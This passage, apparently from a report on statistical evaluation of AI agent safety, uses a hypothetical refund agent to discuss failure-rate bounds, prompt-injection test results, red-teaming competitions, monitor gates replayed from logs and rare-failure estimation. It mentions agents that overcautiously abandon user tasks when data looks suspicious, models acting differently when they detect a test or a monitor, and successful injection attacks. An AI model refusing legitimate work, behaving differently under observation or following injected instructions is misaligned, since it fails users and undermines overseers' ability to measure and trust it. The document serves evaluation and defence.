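A failure rate counts every failure equally, so it can fall while the loss rises. Suppose the 100 attacks that succeeded before the fix obtained an average of $40 each, or $4,000 in total. The fix blocks crude requests for small refunds, but 10 elaborate attacks still succeed and obtain the full $500 each. The same 500 attacks now cause a loss of $5,000, which is 25% more than before, even though the failure rate has dropped by 90%.

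Reporting the severity of the remaining failures is therefore as important as counting them. Anthropic did this for Claude Fable 5. With all safeguards on, 0.3% of attacks on the model's browser agent still succeeded, and staff who checked these by hand found that all of them were in low-severity scenarios.

A fix can also create faults that the original tests don't cover. If the developers tell the refund agent to distrust any document a customer sends, it may start to refuse refunds that the policy requires. The attack test would record this as an improvement. Zorz mentions that agents given standard training against prompt injection can similarly learn to give up whenever data looks suspicious, which stops the attack but leaves the user's task unfinished.

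Even within one test, a fix can appear to help or hurt depending on whether failures are counted by attempt or by scenario. In July 2026, Anthropic reported attacks on Claude Mythos 5 in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Adding a safeguard that scans incoming data for injected instructions reduced the share of successful attempts from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11. The percentages correspond to about 36 and 33 successes out of 8,000 attempts, so both changes could easily be due to chance.

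### How many trials it takes to detect an improvement

Large improvements are easy to detect and small ones are not. To compare two versions with failure rates p₁ and p₂, a tester needs about

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

trials of each version. The 1.645 limits the chance of announcing an improvement that isn't there to 5%. The 0.842 gives the test 80% power, which is the chance of detecting an improvement that is real.

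| True failure rates | Trials of each version |
|---|---|
| From 20% to 2% | 35 |
| From 1% to 0.5% | 3,679 |
| From 0.1% to 0.05% | about 37,100 |

The middle figure, which is Kaur's, rises to 4,670 if the tester also wants to detect an increase in the failure rate. A test with AdvBench's 520 prompts has only a 23% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, so finding no improvement is little evidence that the fix failed.

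Small tests also exaggerate the improvements they detect. With 520 trials of each version, the observed difference has to reach about 0.9 percentage points to be statistically significant, although the true difference is only 0.5. If developers publish only the fixes that appear to work, the published reductions will be too large on average, even if every count is correct.

Kaur says comparing two models is harder than bounding one model's failure rate. That is true when a fix halves a 1% failure rate, since a bound of 1% takes only 299 clean trials. For the refund agent, the bound is harder. Thirty-five attacks on each version would probably be enough to detect a drop from 20% to 2%, but showing that the new version fails in less than 0.1% of attacks would take 2,995 clean trials, whatever the old version's failure rate.

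### What developers have published

Anthropic has published several comparisons of this kind for its browser agents. *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, from August 2025, compared the agent with and without new safeguards. Anthropic did the same for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and reported results for several newer models in July 2026.

| Test | Before | After | Stated size |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, main test | 23.6% | 11.2% | 123 cases in 29 scenarios |
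| August 2025, four browser-specific types of attack | 35.7% | 0% | none |
| November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% | about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts per figure |
| July 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 with extended thinking | 31.5% | 0.08% | 129 scenarios, 10 attempts at each |
| July 2026, Claude Opus 5 with extended thinking | 3.70% | 0% | 129 scenarios, 10 attempts at each |

The August 2025 figures are hard to turn into bounds. A rate of 23.6% is 29 of 123 cases, but no whole number of cases out of 123 gives 11.2%, so the two percentages must have different denominators. If about 14 of 123 attacks succeeded after the fix, the upper bound is about 17%. In the drop from 35.7% to 0%, the starting rate could come from as few as 14 attempts, with 5 successes. Zero successes in 14 attempts after the fix would still leave an upper bound of 19%.

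In November 2025 the attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment, so thousands of attempts may have come from only a few dozen environments. Anthropic did not claim to have solved the problem and said a 1% success rate "still represents meaningful risk".

The July 2026 results are the most informative because Anthropic reported both the number of scenarios and the number of attempts, and kept the test environments out of training. Claude Opus 5 with full safeguards had no failures in 1,290 attempts. That bounds its failure rate on such attacks below 0.23% if every attempt was independent, or below 2.3% if the scenario alone determined the outcome. The failure rate before safeguards contributes little to the bound. In the same table, attacks without safeguards succeeded 0.93% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and 29.7% of the time against Claude Mythos 5. With safeguards, none succeeded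 against either, so both models have the same bound even though the reduction was much larger for Mythos 5.

Later results for Claude Opus 4.5 show that a published reduction can shrink when the attacks change. Anthropic's models eventually reached a 0% attack success rate on the company's original browser test, so it retired that test and hired professional red-teamers, people who attack systems to test them, to supply stronger attacks. Anthropic reports that the safeguards of November 2025 reduced the success rate of these attacks against Opus 4.5 only from 17.6% to 16.7%, a reduction of about 5%, compared with more than 80% in the original comparison. The two tests are not perfectly comparable, because Anthropic had also replaced its grader and switched on extended thinking, which lets the model reason before it acts. Still, a buyer who had treated 1.4% as a limit on the product's failure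 rate would have been wrong by a factor of about twelve on the harder test.

Other researchers have seen the same thing when attackers adapt to a defence. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises two studies of twenty published defences in total, in which most attacks succeeded once the attackers adapted. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), one defence stopped about five in six fixed attacks but only about one in five adapted ones. Defences outside the model may resist attacks better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found that an automated attacker eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself, while a filter in ordinary program code leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

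Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) argues that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases, but that preventing prompt injection in general is impossible. A before-and-after comparison can measure progress on the cases in the test. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security".

### Bounding a changed agent from its logs

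A before-and-after study can establish that a fix helped if it uses attacks that didn't shape the fix, keeps the same grader and settings for both versions, and counts every attack. But testers who want a bound will get a tighter one by running all their attacks on the new version instead of splitting them between the two. At a failure rate of 2%, 1,000 attacks give a bound of about 2.9%, compared with 3.4% from 500.

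A retailer that already runs the agent can also use its logs as evidence. AGENT-RISK, by Zhao and colleagues, shows how much those logs establish about a planned change. In the paper's main example, a second AI model, the monitor, scores the risk of each action the agent proposes, and a gate allows or blocks the action based on that score. The log comes from a period when the gate allowed every action, and the deployer wants to know what would happen under a stricter gate.

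The method replays each logged episode, such as a conversation, and applies the new gate to the recorded scores until its decision differs from the old one. There are three possible cases:

- The new gate never intervenes. The episode would have gone exactly as the log shows, so its outcome counts unchanged.
- The new gate ends the episode. Any harm before that point still counts, harm after it does not, and the deployer declares in advance how to value the interruption itself.
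- The new gate refuses an action and lets the agent try again. The log cannot show what the agent would have done next, because nobody had ever refused it anything.

The probability of harm after the change is the sum of the contributions from these three cases. We can calculate the first two from the log. For episodes that continue after a refusal, the log alone gives only a range, from no further harm to harm in every episode.

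Suppose the retailer has logs of 10,000 independent conversations, and the new gate would refuse a refund in 300 of them and let the agent try again. The other 9,700 include 2 forbidden refunds. With the new gate, the 10,000 conversations could have produced between 2 and 302 forbidden refunds, or 0.02% to 3.02%. The retailer can narrow this range by rerunning only those 300 conversations, each from the moment of the refusal, with a simulated customer. If none of the reruns ends in a forbidden refund, the changed agent has 2 failures in 10,000 trials, which gives an upper bound of about 0.063%.

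Zhao and colleagues tested this approach on an agent that types commands in a bash sandbox, an isolated computer environment. They counted any action that broke the sandbox's written policy as harm. They used one log of 7,200 episodes to assess two gates that let the agent retry. They decided in advance to approve a gate only if the harm rate was at most 25% and the agent completed at least 37% of its tasks, with 95% confidence in each limit.

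| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of episodes in which the gate intervenes | 14% | 41% |
| Harm, from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Harm, after targeted reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm in live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision | rejected | approved |

The log alone was not enough to decide either gate, because both ranges include the 25% limit. An agent that gave up after every refusal would produce the lower end of each range, and one that broke the policy whenever it had another chance would produce the upper end. More logs of the same kind would not have helped, because they would also have contained no refusals.

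For gate 2, the researchers restored and reran the 2,929 episodes in which it would have intervened. The agent caused harm in 387 of the untouched episodes, in another 23 before a refusal at the last step, and in 730 of the remaining reruns. The total was 1,140 of 7,200 episodes, or 15.8%. With an allowance for sampling error, the upper bound was 16.7%, just above the live rate of 16.5%.

Cruder analyses of the same log would have misled the deployer. For example, assuming that every refusal ends the episode gives an estimated harm rate of 24.5% under gate 1, which appears to meet the limit, but the rate in live runs was 28.8%.

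The reruns took half as many agent calls as a live test large enough to reach both decisions reliably, though the researchers worked out the size of that live test afterwards. The saving assumes that the log already exists. If the deployer had to produce the log for this purpose, the log and the reruns together would take about twice as many agent calls as the live test. A retailer with a year of real conversations already has the log, but it also needs a saved copy of the agent's state at each risky step, which ordinary logs may not include.

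Logs can also lack an essential field, such as the step at which harm occurred. Suppose a gate would have stopped an episode at its second step, and the log records only that harm occurred. The gate would have prevented harm at the third step but not at the first, so a cautious assessor has to assume that it prevented nothing. In a test on 300 episodes, Zhao and colleagues could certify that harm under a stopping gate was at most 6.4% when the log recorded harm step by step. Without that field, the lowest ceiling they could certify was 15.9%. In a second log, of 1,000 episodes, the ceiling rose from 5.1% to 11.1%. For the refund agent, the retailer would have to record whether each refund went out before or after the new gate would have acted.

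The method assumes that nothing else changes along with the gate and that the agent does not behave differently because it knows about the gate. The logs cannot confirm either assumption. When the researchers announced the gate in the agent's instructions, it stopped 181 of 400 episodes, compared with 153 when they kept it secret. There were 10 harmful episodes in each case, but replaying the old logs would have given a wrong prediction of the number of stops.

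Reruns must also reproduce live behaviour closely, especially when failures are rare. In all four of the researchers' comparisons, live harm was 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points higher than the reruns had indicated. That difference matters little when the limit is 25%. But in the refund example, the reruns cover 3% of conversations, so an error of 0.8 points among them would shift the overall failure rate by 0.024 points, more than the 0.02% established from the log.

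Replay works best for changes to the controls around an agent. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the model itself, the new one reproduced none of 99 logged episodes, so the old log could not be used to assess it. Many fixes that developers advertise involve retraining the model. To test those, the deployer has to run the new version from the beginning, and if the failures require an attacker, the result will depend on who the attacker is.

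## What can adversarial tests say about a real attacker?

A random sample of ordinary conversations shows how often the refund agent fails with ordinary customers, because they don't know which messages would make it fail and send them only by chance. An attacker searches for those messages, so the sample doesn't show how often the agent would fail under attack.

Suppose the agent always issues a forbidden refund when a customer makes one odd claim, and ordinary customers make it in 1 conversation in a million. The retailer loses about $500 a year this way. A tester who runs 30,000 ordinary conversations will probably see no failures, and the resulting bound of 1 in 10,000 will be correct. But a fraudster who discovers the claim can collect $500 every time, and 1,000 such conversations would cost the retailer $500,000.

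Let h(x) be the probability that message x produces a failure. A random sample bounds the average h(x) over the messages customers send. An attacker's success depends on the largest h(x) among the messages they can find, which can be 1 even when the average is one in a million.

Attackers can often reuse an attack that has worked. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran successful attacks from a public competition. For Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models, at least half of the attacks that had broken a model worked on it again.

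### Repeated attempts

Even an attacker who learns nothing gains from trying again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.1%, an attacker with 20 attempts has a 2% chance of success. With 100 attempts the chance is about 10%, and with 1,000 it is 63%. To hold an attacker with 1,000 attempts to a 5% chance, the retailer needs a success rate per attempt below about 1 in 19,500. Demonstrating that rate at 95% confidence takes about 58,400 test attempts with no successes, by the zero-failure bound.

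Gray Swan ran two competitions that show how many attempts a successful attack takes in practice. Participants competed for prize money by trying to make AI agents break their rules in simulated workplaces. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* covers the first competition, and Dziemian and colleagues cover the second.

| Competition | Models | Participants | Attempts | Successes | Attempts per success |
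|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March to April 2025 | 22 | almost 2,000 | about 1.8 million | over 62,000 | about 29 |
| Late 2025 | 13 | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 | about 31 |

Individual models differed widely from these averages. In the second competition, participants needed about 12 attempts per success against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 200 against Claude Opus 4.5. Successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants did not run out of attacks that worked.

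After the first competition, the organisers replayed a selection of the successful attacks against 19 models. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), one attack per scenario succeeded in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attacks per scenario, at least one succeeded in nearly all scenarios for most models. Repetition alone could explain most of that rise, because if each attack independently had a 20% chance of success, at least one in ten would succeed 89% of the time.

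Real attempts do not all have the same chance of success, however. About 0.5% of some 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. If every attempt had had that chance, and participants had spread their attempts evenly over the competition's 37 scenarios, about 7 scenarios would have gone unbroken, but 24 did. Some scenarios were probably much harder to break than others, although uneven effort would also leave more scenarios unbroken. An attacker stuck with a hard scenario therefore does worse than the formula predicts, and one who can choose an easy scenario does better.

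Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn, because participants had more information than most real attackers. They could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. But other features of the competition push the rates down:

- An attack counted only if the agent's reply also met further conditions, such as showing no sign of the attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official rate of 8.5%. A forbidden refund costs the retailer $500 whether or not the agent mentions it.
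- A few skilled participants produced a disproportionate share of the successes, so the average rate understates what an expert can do.
- The $40,000 prize fund came to less than $5 per successful attack, whereas a fraudster could earn up to $500 from each conversation with the refund agent.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further competition rounds up to August 2026 and a public contest against agents as companies actually deploy them. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the company relaunched its contest in October with $300,000 in prizes. More realistic targets and larger prizes should make the results more relevant to real fraud, but they will still describe only the people who chose to take part.

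### Naming the attacker

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a result depends on the attacker. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, used AI models to attack 100 scenarios automatically and counted a scenario as broken if any attempt succeeded. The table shows their results for one target, Gemini 4 Argon, with the 95% upper confidence bound for each.

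| Attacking model | Attempts allowed per scenario | Scenarios broken, out of 100 | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6, 3.7 or 3.8 Flash (each) | 150 | 0 | 3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 150 | 13 | about 20% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 320 | 34 | about 43% |

A developer who had tested only with the Flash models could have correctly reported that such attackers break fewer than 3% of scenarios of this kind. But a stronger attacker with the same number of attempts broke 13%, more than four times that bound. Running more scenarios with the weaker attackers would have tightened the bound without revealing that a stronger attacker could exceed it.

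The researchers tested whether the model follows instructions from the wrong source. They had switched off the defences outside the model and asked the attackers to trigger harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, so the results do not estimate the risk of Google's finished product. Following the wrong instructions is a risk for the refund agent too, but the share of such lapses that would cost money is unknown.

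A claim about attacks therefore has to name three things:

- **The attacker class**, meaning the skills and tools the attacker has. For the refund agent this could be a customer with no special knowledge, an experienced fraudster, or an automated attacker built on a particular AI model.
- **The budget**, in attempts, time or money.
- **The access**, meaning what the attacker can see and change. When Gemini 3.8 Flash could read the target's reasoning, it broke 8 of the 100 scenarios instead of none.

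For the refund agent, a usable claim would be: "With 95% confidence, an automated attacker built on model M, with 150 attempts and no view of the agent's instructions or reasoning, obtains a forbidden refund in at most 3% of campaigns." The claim would also need a date, because if a developer releases a better attacking model and fraudsters adopt it, the claim can become irrelevant even though the agent hasn't changed.

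The retailer can enforce part of the budget. If it locks an account after 20 refused refund requests, an attacker with one account gets 20 attempts. But an attacker can open more accounts, or practise on a product the retailer doesn't control. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models in their study. Between 44% and 81% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. Attacks that had broken the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. An attacker who has practised on a well-defended model may therefore need only a few attempts on the refund agent, and the retailer would never see the practice attempts that make up the rest of the budget.

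A budget stated in money is easier to compare with what an attacker could gain. The nonprofit FAR.AI searched four AI models for "universal jailbreaks", attacks that get a model to comply with more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a category. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the organisation's press release, puts the cost of finding one at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and concludes that finding one would cost more than $14,200.

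That conclusion is too strong if the $14,200 was the cost of an unsuccessful search. FAR.AI tried 1,500 attacks on each model. By the rule of three, if 1,500 independent attacks all fail, the success rate could still be as high as 1 in 500, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a success would cost about $4,700 on average, a third of what FAR.AI spent. Either sum would be a small investment for a fraudster who could reuse an attack on the refund agent, since 29 refunds of $500 would recover $14,200.

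### The campaign as the trial

Prompts within an attack are not independent trials. An attacker uses each answer to choose the next message, so the hundredth attempt may be far more likely to succeed than the first. Kaur therefore counts the whole attack as one trial. A second independent trial needs a different attacker, or a fresh copy of an automated one, that knows nothing about the first attack.

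Kurakin and colleagues' strongest attacker broke 34 of 100 scenarios with at most 32,000 attempts in total. If it used most of that budget, about 1 attempt in 1,000 succeeded. A developer could describe the same test as a 0.1% attack success rate or as a 34% chance that a campaign succeeds. The 34% figure is closer to what the retailer needs to know, because a fraudster doesn't stop after one attempt.

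Results also can't be safely extrapolated to a larger number of attempts. The attacker broke 13 scenarios within 150 attempts each. If its chance of success per attempt had stayed the same, it would have broken about 26 within 320 attempts, but it broke 34. It may have learned from its earlier attempts, although chance could also explain the difference. A retailer that wants to make a claim about 320 attempts should therefore allow the attacker 320 attempts per scenario in the test.

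Most published evidence looks much weaker when each campaign counts as one trial. If one red team attacks the refund agent for a month, sends 5,000 messages and obtains no refund, that is one trial without a failure. At 95% confidence, the upper bound on the attackers' success rate is then 95%, so the result does not rule out that 19 out of 20 such teams would succeed. Ten campaigns without a refund lower the bound to 26%, and it takes 59 to reach 5%.

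A public competition can supply campaigns in such numbers. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, between 130 and 160 people attacked most of the models. If 150 people had attacked a model independently and none had succeeded, the upper bound on the share of such people who could break it would have been 2%. The same calculation for the 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 would have given an upper bound of 0.025% on the success rate per attempt, which is a less useful quantity.

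### What a failed attack is worth

A retailer will rarely be able to pay for 59 expert campaigns. A few can still be strong evidence if the retailer knows how good the red team is at finding faults, and Kaur shows how to calculate that strength. Let q₁ be the probability that a campaign succeeds against a faulty agent and q₀ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. After n independent campaigns with no success, the likelihood ratio is

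[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

This is the probability of the clean result if the agent were faulty, divided by the probability of that result if the agent were acceptable. Multiplying it by the earlier odds that the agent is faulty gives the new odds. The rates below are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements.

| Success against faulty agents (q₁) | Success against acceptable agents (q₀) | Clean campaigns | Odds that the agent is faulty |
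|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | fall ninefold |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 1 | fall by a third |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 5 | fall 7.6-fold |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | any number | do not change |

One clean campaign by a team that breaks 90% of faulty agents and 10% of acceptable ones is stronger evidence that an agent is acceptable than five clean campaigns by a team that breaks 90% of faulty agents and 85% of acceptable ones. Both teams could advertise a 90% success rate, but the second breaks almost every agent, so its failure to break this one was probably luck. With a fixed set of prompts meant to distinguish a 0.1% failure rate from a 0.05% rate, it would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure to shift the odds as much as one clean campaign by the first team.

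Suppose again that a buyer faces 90 faulty agents and 10 acceptable ones. On average, nine of the faulty agents and nine of the acceptable ones would survive a campaign by the first team, so an agent that survives has a 50% chance of being faulty. If the second team ran the campaign instead, that chance would be 86%. The buyer might reasonably want the first team to run a second campaign, because an agent that survived both of its campaigns would have only a 10% chance of being faulty.

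To use this calculation, the retailer has to measure q₁, which it can't do on an agent whose condition is unknown. If a red team fails to obtain a refund, either the agent is sound or the team missed the fault. The retailer therefore needs a positive control, a system known to have the fault. It could build ten copies of the agent, give each a different flaw in how it handles refunds, and have the team attack each one without knowing the flaw. Kaur notes that AI laboratories routinely build reference models of this kind, but almost none report how often their red teams break them.

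A small number of controls leaves a lot of uncertainty. If the team breaks nine of the ten flawed copies, the best estimate of q₁ is 90%, but the lower limit at 95% confidence is 61%. If it also breaks one of ten acceptable agents, the best estimate of q₀ is 10%, but the upper limit is 39%. A clean campaign reduces the odds of a fault ninefold at the best estimates, but only by about a third at those two limits.

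The control must also resemble the real danger. Flaws that developers plant may be easier to find than unknown flaws, which would make the measured q₁ too high. Kaur adds that some models may behave differently when they detect a test, so a red team could do worse against the real target than against the reference model. Measuring q₀ is even harder because it requires agents that are known to be acceptable, which is what the test is meant to establish. Kaur's remedy is to use an upper bound on q₀, which understates the value of a clean result.

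The likelihood ratio also does not bound the failure rate. It compares two descriptions of the agent, "faulty" and "acceptable", that someone has to define in advance. If an acceptable agent is one that loses at most $50,000 a year to fraud, a retailer that relies on the ratio has to show that its acceptable reference agents lose no more than that and its faulty ones lose more.

### PROSAC, a certificate against listed attacks

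A tester who can list the attacks in advance can make a formal guarantee about all of them at once. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024) developed such a certificate in *PROSAC*. The certifier chooses α, the highest tolerable failure rate under attack (10% in their experiments), and ζ, the highest acceptable probability of false certification (5%).

The certifier fixes one attack, its budget, and a finite list of settings that the attacker could choose, such as the number of steps the attack takes. The test then works as follows:

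1. Assume that the model is unsafe, meaning that under at least one setting the attack causes failures at a rate above α.
2. Attack a random sample of inputs at a given setting, and count those that the model handled correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it.
3. Calculate a p-value for that setting, which limits the probability of seeing so few failures if the true rate were above α.
4. Repeat this for the other settings and keep the largest p-value. If it is no greater than ζ, reject the assumption and certify the model.

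Using the largest p-value means the model has to pass at the attacker's best setting. It also avoids the problem of choosing the best of several runs. An unsafe model has a failure rate above α in at least one setting, and it can be certified only if it also passes there, which happens with probability at most ζ. The certifier can therefore check any number of settings without dividing the 5% among them.

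The researchers tested the method on nine image classifiers, using 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. At that sample size, a model passes only if the attack's most damaging setting causes at most about 80 failures. Testing every setting would take too long, so they used a search that chooses each new setting based on earlier results. The search may miss the worst setting, so the formal guarantee requires a threshold stricter than ζ.

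The budget in these tests is how much the attacker may alter an image. Feng and colleagues fix it because no certifier could control the risk from an attacker who could make changes of any size. As they raised the budget, the models generally became harder to certify. Attackers who could see a model's internal workings also did more damage with smaller changes than attackers who could not. A certificate against one attack at one budget therefore does not cover a larger budget, a different attack or an attacker with more access.

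The refund agent would be harder to certify this way. A small change to an image has a clear mathematical size, but a customer can write anything, and two messages that differ by one word may have very different effects. A limit on the number of attempts could replace the limit on image changes. The retailer could then list the automated attackers it is worried about, run each in enough independent campaigns, and require the agent to pass against every attacker. With α at 10% and no successful attacks, an exact binomial test needs 29 campaigns per attacker. The certificate would cover only those attackers, so its value would depend on whether a real fraudster does anything not on the list.

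A list of attacks also cannot cover every choice of timing. Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that no finite assessment can exclude an attacker who stays inactive until the assessment ends.

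## Can failures too rare to appear in ordinary tests be bounded?

Even without an attacker, a test can miss a failure because the failure is rare. If the refund agent makes a particular mistake in 1 conversation in a million, it will make that mistake about once a year. To show by the zero-failure method that the rate is no higher than that, the retailer would need about 3 million conversations without the mistake, which is three years of its real traffic.

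The effort would be pointless for this retailer, because the mistake costs it only about $500 a year. Rare failures matter when a single one is very damaging, as in ultra-reliable aircraft systems, or when the system is used much more. A vendor that sold the same agent to 1,000 such retailers would see the mistake about 1,000 times a year.

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn about rare failures from fewer trials. Their methods produce estimates, lower bounds or upper bounds, which are easy to confuse. An estimate is a best guess that may be too high or too low. A lower bound is a rate the true rate does not fall below. After 3,000 clean conversations, the estimate and the lower bound are both 0, but the upper bound is 0.1%. A claim that losses will stay under a limit requires an upper bound.

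### Sampling from a copy that fails more often

A failure can be rare because customers seldom send the message that triggers it, or because the agent seldom gives the bad answer, even to a common message. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied the second kind by giving five open models the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, without any wording designed to trick the models. They took one answer per request with randomness switched off, then 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request.

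| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Most of the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B is real, unless the grader misreads Llama's refusals much more often than Olmo-3-7B's. With so many answers per request, even rare grader errors could produce much of this rise. A grader that wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests. But the actual grader flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo. Even if all of those flags were wrong, its false alarm rate would be only about 1 in 50,000 answers.

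Drawing 10,000 answers to every message is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduced the cost with importance sampling, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events. The tester draws answers from an altered copy of the model that fails more often, then corrects for the alteration. Let p(y) be the probability that the original model gives answer y to a certain message, q(y) the probability that the copy gives it, and f(y) equal 1 if the answer is a failure and 0 if not. The estimate from k answers is

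(1/k) × Σ f(yᵢ) × p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ).

The tester can calculate p and q because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns each a probability. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer.

Suppose the refund agent answers a certain message with a forbidden refund 1 time in 10,000, and the altered copy does so half the time. About 250 of 500 answers from the copy will be forbidden refunds. Each is 5,000 times as likely to come from the copy as from the original, so it counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. The total is 0.05 failures in 500 answers, which gives an estimated failure rate of 1 in 10,000 for the original. Five hundred answers from the original would contain no forbidden refunds 95% of the time.

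In this ideal case, 500 answers from the copy give as precise an estimate as 5 million from the original. The gain is smaller in practice because the alteration changes the probability of some bad answers more than others, which makes the weights p/q uneven. Angell and colleagues matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

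They made the copy by activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it writes. For harmful requests, they weakened the signal associated with refusing. Stronger steering produces more failures but also more uneven weights, so they used an automatic search to choose the settings. This requires access to the model's internal parameters, so a retailer that rents a model over the internet would have to ask the vendor to run the test.

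The researchers checked their estimates against 10,000 plainly sampled answers per request, too few to confirm very small probabilities. A failure with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would be absent from 10,000 answers 90% of the time. They also excluded from the comparison any request for which plain sampling found no failure, which would be about 82% of requests for Olmo-3-7B. Some of their estimates, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, are far too small for this check to confirm.

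### Failures that the altered copy misses

The correction works only if the copy can produce every failure that the original can. Suppose the agent can fail on a message in two ways. It waives the return deadline out of sympathy in 1 answer in 100,000, and it misreads the currency and refunds too much in 9 answers in 100,000. Its true failure rate on that message is 1 in 10,000.

A copy steered towards leniency might waive the deadline half the time but misread the currency in 1 answer in a million. A run of 500 answers would then almost certainly contain about 250 waived deadlines and no currency mistakes. The estimated failure rate would be 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the true rate, but it would look precise because the 250 failures would all have similar weights.

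Importance sampling is unbiased, meaning its estimates are right on average over many runs. In this example, about 1 run in 2,000 would include a currency mistake, and that one answer, with a weight of 90, would push the estimate to about 18%. A tester who makes only one run would almost always get a figure ten times too low.

Angell and colleagues blend the copy's probabilities with the original's, so every answer the original can give has some chance of appearing. This satisfies the method's formal condition, but that chance may still be so small that the answer is unlikely to appear in 500 draws.

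The same property provides a lower bound. An estimate that is never negative and is right on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20 times the true rate, so dividing it by 20 gives a lower bound at 95% confidence. No similar rule limits how far the estimate can fall below the true rate, so an upper bound would need additional information, such as a proven limit on the weights.

Each estimate also applies to only one message. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword the requests, without trying to make them more effective, the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For Phi-4, one rewording raised it from about 1 in a million to 19%. A low estimate for one message is therefore weak evidence that the risk is low when a customer words the same request differently.

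The refund agent would be harder to assess than these models because it holds whole conversations. The researchers give a formula for conversations but did not test it. The formula needs a simulated customer and multiplies the ratios p/q from every turn. Multiplying more ratios would tend to make the weights even more uneven.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest messages

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the risk from the worst message in a set far too large for a developer to test. For each test message, they measured the probability of a bad answer, even if no bad answer had appeared. They then studied how the highest of these probabilities grew as they added messages.

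Their method comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values. Under fairly general conditions, the upper end of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel shape. They convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). If S(ψ) is the share of messages that score above ψ, then for high scores

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

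which is a straight line. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger numbers of messages.

Suppose that in a test of the refund agent, the riskiest message in every 100 typically has a failure probability of 1 in 10⁶, and the riskiest in every 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10⁴. Ten times as many messages reduced the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. On the straight line, each further tenfold increase reduces the exponent by a third of its current value.

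| Number of messages | Failure probability of the riskiest message |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 15 (forecast) |

To check such forecasts, the researchers had an AI model write 100,000 requests for dangerous information about each of 19 chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 requests would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

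The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts, the 28% that were off by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of over 3,000 on average. Most of those errors probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average gap between forecast and actual probabilities was below 0.02.

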